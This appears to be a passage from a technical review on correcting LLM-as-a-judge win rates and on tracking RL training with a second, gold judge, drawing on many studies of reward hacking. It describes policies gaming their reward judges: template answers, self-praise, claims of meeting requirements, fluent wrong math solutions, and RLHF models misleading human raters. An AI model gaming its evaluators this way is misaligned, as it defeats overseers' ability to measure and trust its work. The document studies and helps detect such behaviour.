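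$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true win rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

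If the judge reports a 62% win rate for P over S, and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75, the corrected win rate is 0.37/0.55, or 67%. But if the team measured those rates on other models' answers, they may not hold for P. RLHF may have trained P to write bad answers that the judge favors, lowering the specificity on P's answers to, say, 0.60. The corrected win rate is then 0.22/0.40, or 55%. If the judge also overrates P's good answers, raising the sensitivity to 0.90, the corrected win rate is 44%, and P is worse than S. Because the correction depends on how the judge treats P's answers, the human labels used to measure its error rates have to come from comparisons that include those answers.

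*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that borrowed error rates can badly mislead. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two LLM judges put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared sensitivity and specificity increased those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both 95% intervals for Gemma's lead were entirely below zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single pair of rates fit both models.

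Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful, running from about −64 to +53 points for one judge. The intervals widened because the correction divides every error by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge grading Gemma's answers, J was 0.09, so errors grew about elevenfold.

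A direct comparison of P with S needs only one set of error rates, measured on pairs of their answers. If the team instead compares each of them with a third model, it needs a separate set for each comparison. Either way, the report should give the sensitivity and specificity with their own intervals, so readers can see how much the correction depends on them.

### What the correction costs in precision

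The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here p is the observed win rate on n judged pairs, and θ is the corrected win rate. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ human-judged wins, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ human-judged losses. In the 67% example, with 2,000 judged pairs and 200 human labels, the standard error is 5.6 points. The 200 labels alone would have given a standard error of 3.3 points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise.

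Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. Even in the most favorable case, with unlimited judged pairs and a true win rate of 50%, a judge that errs equally in both directions has to be right about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

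### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on the unlabeled pairs and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the labeled ones. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, and it also works when ties count as half a point. Suppose the judge gives P a win rate of 62% on 2,000 unlabeled pairs. On 200 other pairs, people give P 55% and the judge gives it 63%. The judge overstates P's win rate by 8 points on the labeled pairs, so the estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

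*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the estimate's variance as the variance of the judge's scores divided by 2,000 plus the variance of the human-minus-judge differences divided by 200. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the standard error is 3.3 points, slightly better than the 3.5 points from the human labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, it is 4.0 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

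A tuned version avoids this loss. It starts from the human average and moves by a fraction λ of the gap between the judge's averages on the unlabeled and labeled pairs:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge on unlabeled} - \text{judge on labeled})$$

The best λ is the covariance between the human and judge scores, divided by the product of the judge scores' variance and (1 + 200/2,000). If the judge's scores barely correlate with the human scores, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With the best λ, the standard error is never larger than it would be using the human labels alone. The team has to estimate λ from the labels, so this guarantee is only approximate when labels are few.

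All the methods fit this formula. Setting λ to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned method. When the error rates come from the same labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J. The table shows the result of each method on the example.

| Method | λ at 20% disagreement | Estimate | Standard error at 20% disagreement | Standard error at 30% |
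|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 55.0% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.56 | 54.4% | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 1 | 54.0% | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.72 | 53.3% | 5.1 points | 8.8 points |

The best corrected estimate of P's win rate is 54.4%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 60%. Because that interval includes 50%, the result doesn't establish that people prefer P. The raw win rate of 62%, with a standard error of only 1.1 points on 2,000 pairs, makes P's lead look larger and more certain than the corrected estimate supports.

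Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the labeled pairs have a different true win rate from the rest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because it needs labeled pairs that represent the unlabeled ones. RLHF is likely to change the judge's error rates as well as the win rate, so reusing old labels is risky with either method. Labeling a random sample of the current comparisons between P and S meets the requirements of both methods, and the tuned method then gives the smallest error.

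The pairs that people label have to be a random sample. If people label only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure, the judge's average error on those pairs won't apply to the others.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, adding 2,000 machine verdicts to 200 human labels gives the precision of about 296 human labels. Even an unlimited number of machine verdicts would raise this only to about 311. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

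Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Such a judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it provides. The proof assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the labeled items are a random sample, and that the method uses only the scores, without modeling how errors depend on the prompt. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

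Probability scores from the judge can help a little, but prediction-powered inference has the same limit under a similar condition. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Sorting the prompts into groups and sampling from each can also avoid this limit, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models.

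The theorem's condition needs care with win rates, because a win rate doesn't measure ability. A policy that wins 55% of the time against S may be excellent, and a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs falls outside the theorem. But the formula with ρ still applies. Near a 50% win rate, a judge with balanced errors has to agree with the human labels more than 85% of the time to reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. If a judge matched single human labels only 73% of the time, the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers matched one another, 200 human labels plus the judge's verdicts would be as informative as at most about 254 human labels alone. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts did not double the value of the human labels for any of the six models.

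A high agreement rate guarantees little about a judge's bias or how much its verdicts can reduce the error bar. Suppose people prefer P in 90% of comparisons, and a judge ignores the answers and picks P at random 90% of the time. The judge agrees with people on 82% of pairs and gives the right win rate, but its verdicts contain no information that could reduce the error bar. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 80% agreement can be wrong about a win rate by up to 20 points in either direction.

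### Testing whether a judge can replace annotators

A team that wants to stop collecting human labels needs evidence that the judge is at least as good as a typical annotator. Messing points to statistical tests for this by Calderon and colleagues (2025). In a simple version, several people label the same pairs, and the team leaves out one person at a time to check whether the judge matches the others as often as that person does.

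The team should decide in advance how far below a person the judge may fall, for example five points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely find one. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as 9 points, so a five-point limit may need several times as many pairs.

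Even a judge that agrees with people about as often as another person does can give misleading win rates, as AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 judge prompt did. This can happen because a single judge repeats the same mistake on every prompt that triggers it, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel when a team averages their labels.

The team should therefore also check which model the errors favor. In the example with 20% disagreement, the judge differs from people on 40 of the 200 labeled pairs. A judge that is 8 points too generous to P must favor P on 28 of those pairs and S on 12. If its errors were equally likely to favor either model, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This judge might pass a test of agreement, but it can't replace people in measuring P's gain. A judge that passes both tests can be trusted only for the checkpoint it was tested on.

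### When the judge's prompt overfits its labels

Teams often use human labels to improve the judge's instructions, then cite its agreement with those same labels as evidence that it works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this failed for a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time.

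The full set includes the original 15 directories. If the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers scored only the first 15 directories, and a language model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Even 51.9% may be too high, since it is the result for the best of six versions that Wahi tried on the full set.

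Larger label sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 labeled pairs, and the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 75% under every prompt. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.3 points. If the errors were unrelated, the highest measured rate would be about 83%. The inflation will be smaller than that because the 20 results use the same pairs and are therefore correlated.

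Reusing these labels to correct the win rate would understate the judge's errors and make the correction too small. The 800-prompt plan already sets aside 100 labeled prompts for choosing the instructions. The labels for the correction should come from a new random sample of the main comparisons, collected after the team has finalized the judge's prompt.

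## Following a training run with a second judge

Comparing the finished policy with S gives one figure for the whole run. If the answers improve for 240 steps and then get worse for 360, that figure shows only the net result, and the team may release a worse checkpoint than an earlier one. Judging saved checkpoints shows roughly when the improvement stopped. This matters most when a training judge supplies the reward, because that judge usually applies the same criteria at every step and the policy has many chances to find a shortcut to meeting them.

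### Two curves

The team sets aside prompts that training never uses. Every 20 steps or so, the policy answers all of them, and both the training judge and a gold judge grade the answers. The gold judge should be a stronger model from another family. Plotting the two judges' scores against the training step gives a proxy curve for the training judge and a gold curve for the gold judge. Both should rise while the answers are improving. If the gold curve then falls while the proxy curve keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge's errors.

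The distance between the curves is much less informative, since a strict gold judge may score every answer 30 points lower from the start. A constant bias like this shifts the judge's whole curve, but it cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's, just as it does in a comparison with S. It therefore can't make the gold judge's curve fall while the other one rises.

However, the gold judge's average error can change even if its biases don't, because training changes the answers. Suppose the gold judge deducts five points from any answer that contains a list, whether or not the list helps. If training increases the share of answers with lists from 8% to 50%, the average gold score falls by 2.1 points with no loss of quality. If the gold judge instead had the same bias toward lists as the training judge, its average score could keep rising after quality had begun to fall.

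Human ratings of answers from early, middle and late checkpoints can reveal such a change. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three authors rated 150 answers for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another, but seemed to rate some answers as less harmful than they did. The paper therefore uses the judge to track changes in harm during training, not to measure absolute levels. This assumes the judge is equally lenient at every step, which agreement over all 150 answers can't establish.

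Both judges need to grade the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) used one Gemini model for both the reward and the evaluation, and the average score it gave rose from 0.756 to 0.795. A GPT model then graded new answers, and its average score rose less, from 0.772 to 0.795. Because both the answers and the judge changed, comparing the two gains can't show how much of the first came from using the same model for reward and evaluation.

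When the gold judge is much stronger than the training judge, it is easy to overlook that it must also come from a different model family. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to evaluate policies trained against either a small Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B. Any preferences that the two GPT-OSS models share would favor the policies trained against GPT-OSS-20B.

A disagreement between judges at a single checkpoint isn't enough to conclude that training caused it. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of running seven models, six of which had been trained against judges. One LLM judge scored every model higher in the paper's proposed continuous mode, by up to 8.4%, while a judge from another model family scored all seven lower in that mode. The judges disagreed even about the seventh model, which had no such training, so at least part of the disagreement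 came from the judges' own preferences.

### A gold score that peaked early

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt (16 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the medical run on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

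For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy scores, so chance may explain part of this three-point fall. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, which is too large a drop for chance to explain.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out that the gold judge's errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to the science prompts hit the length limit. On the medical test at step 600, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of the criteria they graded, while the reverse happened on 2.5%. This supports their interpretation that the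 policy had learned templates that satisfied the training judge. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, though, so another run might peak at a different step.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a different random part of each rubric at every step before computing the reward. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. With about half the criteria removed, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. The peaks barely changed, so the method mostly slows the later decline. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have worked at least as well.

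Monitoring needs far fewer verdicts than training, so a team can afford a better judge for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as gpt-4o-mini. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, grading 1,000 answers with Sonnet at each of 30 checkpoints would cost $720, assuming 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per answer.

### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

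The curves show that the judges diverge but not what the policy is learning at that point. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they find the rubric criteria that the training judge now marks as met but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checks the same answers against those criteria:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

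They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a weak judge and, in separate runs, against a strong one.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit, Mahmoud and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds. But the rate is hard to interpret by itself. Some credits are new only because the policy worded an answer differently, so the rate would be above zero even without any exploitation. The rate can also rise because the policy makes fewer real improvements. If real new credits fall from 60 points of weight to 20 while false ones stay at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. A team should therefore also report the amount of newly credited weight.

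In the weak medical run, the panel's own scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and were still 0.36 at step 450, which suggests that the policy mostly stopped improving. When GPT-4.1 graded responses to a sample of HealthBench prompts, the same run's score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the strong run kept almost all of its gain.

This difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts' labels on answers by older GPT-4 models, using a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong judge was as good as the panel on this test, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong runs may have been deserved.

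Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 rejected credits by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger gold judge may therefore still miss some of the same errors.

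In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure but compare the policy with its starting model instead of an earlier checkpoint. They take the answers that earn a higher reward than the starting model's and calculate what share of them a judge used only for evaluation classifies as reward hacking. In several runs on questions about images, the judge found hacking more often among these answers than among all the policy's answers. The judge belonged to the same Qwen3-VL family as the policy and may have missed some hacking.

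### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. A model's answers score much higher on a rubric if it can read the rubric first. In the weak medical run, the panel scored such answers between 0.75 and 0.83, and the policy's ordinary answers at most 0.38. Successful training should make the policy write these better answers without seeing the rubric.

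To measure this, the team puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each prompt. It then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, Δ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

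Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher. In the weak runs, Δ peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell, while the proxy score kept rising almost to the end. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the highest Δ had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest proxy score was 0.45% to 1.81% below. The benefit of choosing by Δ was therefore modest in these runs, but it would matter more in a run that declined as sharply as Yang and colleagues' science run.

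### When both judges use the same rubric

The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap both rely on the rubric to define a good answer. If the rubric leaves out something important, neither will show that the policy is neglecting it.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the same three frontier models compare the trained policy with its starting model, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

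| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The balance of the rubrics may explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more correct claims and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

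The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They were instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. With a simpler prompt, the judges might have preferred the starting model less strongly.

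Writing new evaluation criteria helps only partly. HealthBench's rubrics were not used in this training, but they also put 76% of their weight on what a response includes. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while its overall rating on HealthBench prompts, judged without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The gold curve in Yang and colleagues' medical run also used HealthBench rubrics, so it may have missed similar losses.

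A gain can also show up when the judge doesn't use the training rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges that never saw the rubric rated a retrieval system's answers against reference answers, and both confirmed the improvement. Such a comparison is worth adding at a few checkpoints, because a judge that uses the training rubric can miss whatever the rubric omits.

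### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary run, nobody knows all the training judge's biases, so it is hard to tell whether a monitoring method has found them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases. They added half a point to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They tried four features on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy.

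The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows the approximate step at which this began. The odds ratio, measured during the first 60 steps, compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Planted preference | Task | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
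| Blessing phrases | Medical | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |

On each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature had been more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such features along with the good answers, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. They suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. A run that shows no exploit at step 400 may therefore still develop one later, and a team that grades only the last checkpoint may miss an exploit that began before step 100.

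A team can test a proposed gold judge the same way, by training a small policy with a planted bias and checking whether the gold curve responds. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some evaluations would fail this test. After training with the self-praise bonus, the policy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Their own "clean" score is the training judge's score without the bonus, so it still contains that judge's natural errors.

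An exploit similar to self-praise also appeared in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where no one had planted it. As the policy trained on rubrics, its answers increasingly included claims that they met the requirements, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the suspicious answers with a prompt that told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

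Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking without seeing the clean score. It compares answers from early and late steps, and its better version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The policy had exploited the bias in all six, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. But the comparison with simpler monitors suggests that any team could benefit from regularly reading answers to the same prompts from early and late checkpoints side by side, which takes little effort.

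### When the gold judge chooses the checkpoint

A team that finds a peak in the gold curve will naturally want to release the checkpoint at that peak. If it does, the gold judge has helped select the policy, so the judge's score for that checkpoint is no longer an independent measurement.

Part of the problem is luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. With 30 equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 1.6 points on each win rate, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true rate by about 3.3 points on average if the errors were independent. Checkpoints that answer the same prompts have some error in common, and if this shared error makes up half the error variance, the excess falls to about 2.3 points. *Autorubric* reports p-values for a checkpoint chosen from ten and warns that they aren't corrected for that selection.

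Testing on new prompts removes the effect of luck on the gold score, but not the effect of matching the gold judge's preferences. Selection alone can exploit a judge, as it does in best-of-n sampling. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the judge answered each question before scoring candidates so that it could compare them with its own answer. On a task that the judge couldn't solve, repeated selection made the results worse in both trials, and in one of them the candidates ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's answer. Wahi describes a prompt-improvement system that learned which keywords raised a judge's scores and began every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

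Using a judge to choose one of 30 checkpoints puts much less optimization pressure on it than using it to produce thousands of reward scores. The pressure grows if the team also uses the judge to compare training runs, revise the rubric and choose settings. Human labels can lose their independence in the same way. *RecurSE* (2026) keeps a set of human-verified labels out of the reward but uses it to decide when to stop training. The set can still guide that decision, but the final checkpoint's score on it will tend to be too high.

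The final comparison with S therefore needs new prompts and an evaluator that was not used to make these choices. This can be an LLM judge from a third family, although its errors may correlate with those of the first two. Fresh human ratings are safer, and affordable because only the chosen checkpoint needs them. At AlpacaFarm's rates, judging 800 pairs once would cost about a third of the estimated cost of grading all 30 checkpoints with the gold judge.

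## Answers that win over judges and people without being better

Even an evaluator that played no part in choosing the checkpoint can miss flaws in the answers. A policy that exploits its training judge sometimes learns answers that judges not used in training also rate too highly, and people can make the same mistake.

### High scores for poor answers

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges used in training work better when they reason before grading. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of those grades. Some learned to output a grade immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against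 these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Judges that didn't reason produced the usual pattern. They ended up giving most policies the top grade, while the gold judge's grades peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's grades kept rising, so a team plotting both curves would have seen no warning. The rise was slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

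Liu and colleagues then read about 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The answers were poor, and all of them exploited the grader in the same way. The gold judge's instructions already required very low grades for answers crafted to win high ones. Several rewrites of the instructions, some aimed at this exploit, didn't help.

On Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and well above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Those figures include a correction for length and formatting, which raised the policy's score from 85.6%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and math, it scored only 39.1%. The policies trained from Qwen models didn't reach this level. But another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs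 of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where GPT-4.1's own answers score 60.6%.

### What independence did and didn't prevent

In this experiment the gold judge was closely connected to the training judges, because it had supplied their labels and, for some, their reasoning. The table shows how well several training judges agreed with the gold judge and how the gold judge graded the policies trained against them. Agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

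| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on grades only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The 14B judges agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B judge did, so agreement doesn't explain the difference. The policies won over the gold judge only when their training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision is important. But a judge that learns to copy the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so that answers that exploit the training judge also exploit the gold judge.

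That can't explain the Arena-Hard result, because GPT-4.1 supplied neither labels nor reasoning. It also compared pairs instead of grading single answers, and used a different prompt. So the exploit worked even on a judge that had no part in the training. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used no other judge on this benchmark, so we don't know whether a judge from another developer would have detected the exploit. Newer judges might also do better.

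### Math problems settle the question

When two judges disagree about a story, it is hard to prove which one is right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. The training judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how likely the judge rated the solution to be correct. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 held-out problems after 150 training steps. Before training, the policy answered 33% of them correctly.

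| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% to 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% to 91% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% to 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% to 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% to 58% | 33% |

In the run with the 3B Qwen judge, the judge accepted 91 of every 100 answers. At least 66 of those 91 were wrong, even assuming it accepted every correct answer. The wrong solutions were fluent and looked ordinary. The 7B Qwen judge accepted one from a larger policy in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

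To check whether the training recipe was the cause, Wang repeated it, rewarding correct answers instead of using a judge. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas no judge had produced a clear gain. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under the judges may therefore come from the recipe, but its decline probably doesn't. On the original 200 problems, it was still at 32% after 150 steps when rewarded for correct answers, compared with 25% under the 3B judge.

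Wang also showed a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. On a scale from 0 (it accepted them no more often than ordinary wrong answers) to 1 (it accepted all of them), answers that had won over the 3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, and those that had won over a 1.5B judge scored 0.05 or less. Part of what the policies learned therefore worked on an unrelated judge, although the answer-matching program had misread a few correct answers in the 7B runs as wrong.

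Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges that best separated right from wrong solutions before training accepted fewer of the wrong ones late in training. But the policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 8 billion and answered yes or no without reasoning. Each combination had only two to four runs. These experiments show that acceptance can rise while accuracy falls, but not how often this happens with current frontier models.

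### Which of a judge's errors a policy finds

A policy doesn't necessarily exploit a judge's worst weakness first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answers that some judges accept as correct. Before training, they calculated the expected number of rewards each kind would earn per training step by multiplying how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it.

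Suppose a policy writes one kind of bad answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them. It writes another kind 0.5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of those. In a step with 256 answers, the policy gets about three rewards for the more common kind and about one for the rarer kind, so it should learn the more common kind first.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the kind of trick that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the starting kind in only 6 of those runs. A team therefore needs to test the judge against known tricks and also sample from the policy to see which tricks it is likely to produce.

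Exploitation happened only on hard prompts. The training used GRPO with groups of eight answers, so an accepted answer got more credit when the others in its group failed. A bad answer's normalized reward is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight to earn a reward, and about 0.5 if it is one of six that do.

Lyu and colleagues planted these answers in the policy's fine-tuning data because the original policy almost never wrote them, producing only 19 in about 175,000 answers. Runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Their method predicts which error a policy finds first when it could find several, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find one.

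### When raters approve more and get more wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a model trained on judgments of such arguments or from a general one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. In the other task, the policy wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

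Thirty-five people hired for their experience in reading and question answering judged the answers about the stories. They had the story in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody in either group knew whether an answer came from the trained policy. Each task used 250 questions. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong.

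| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

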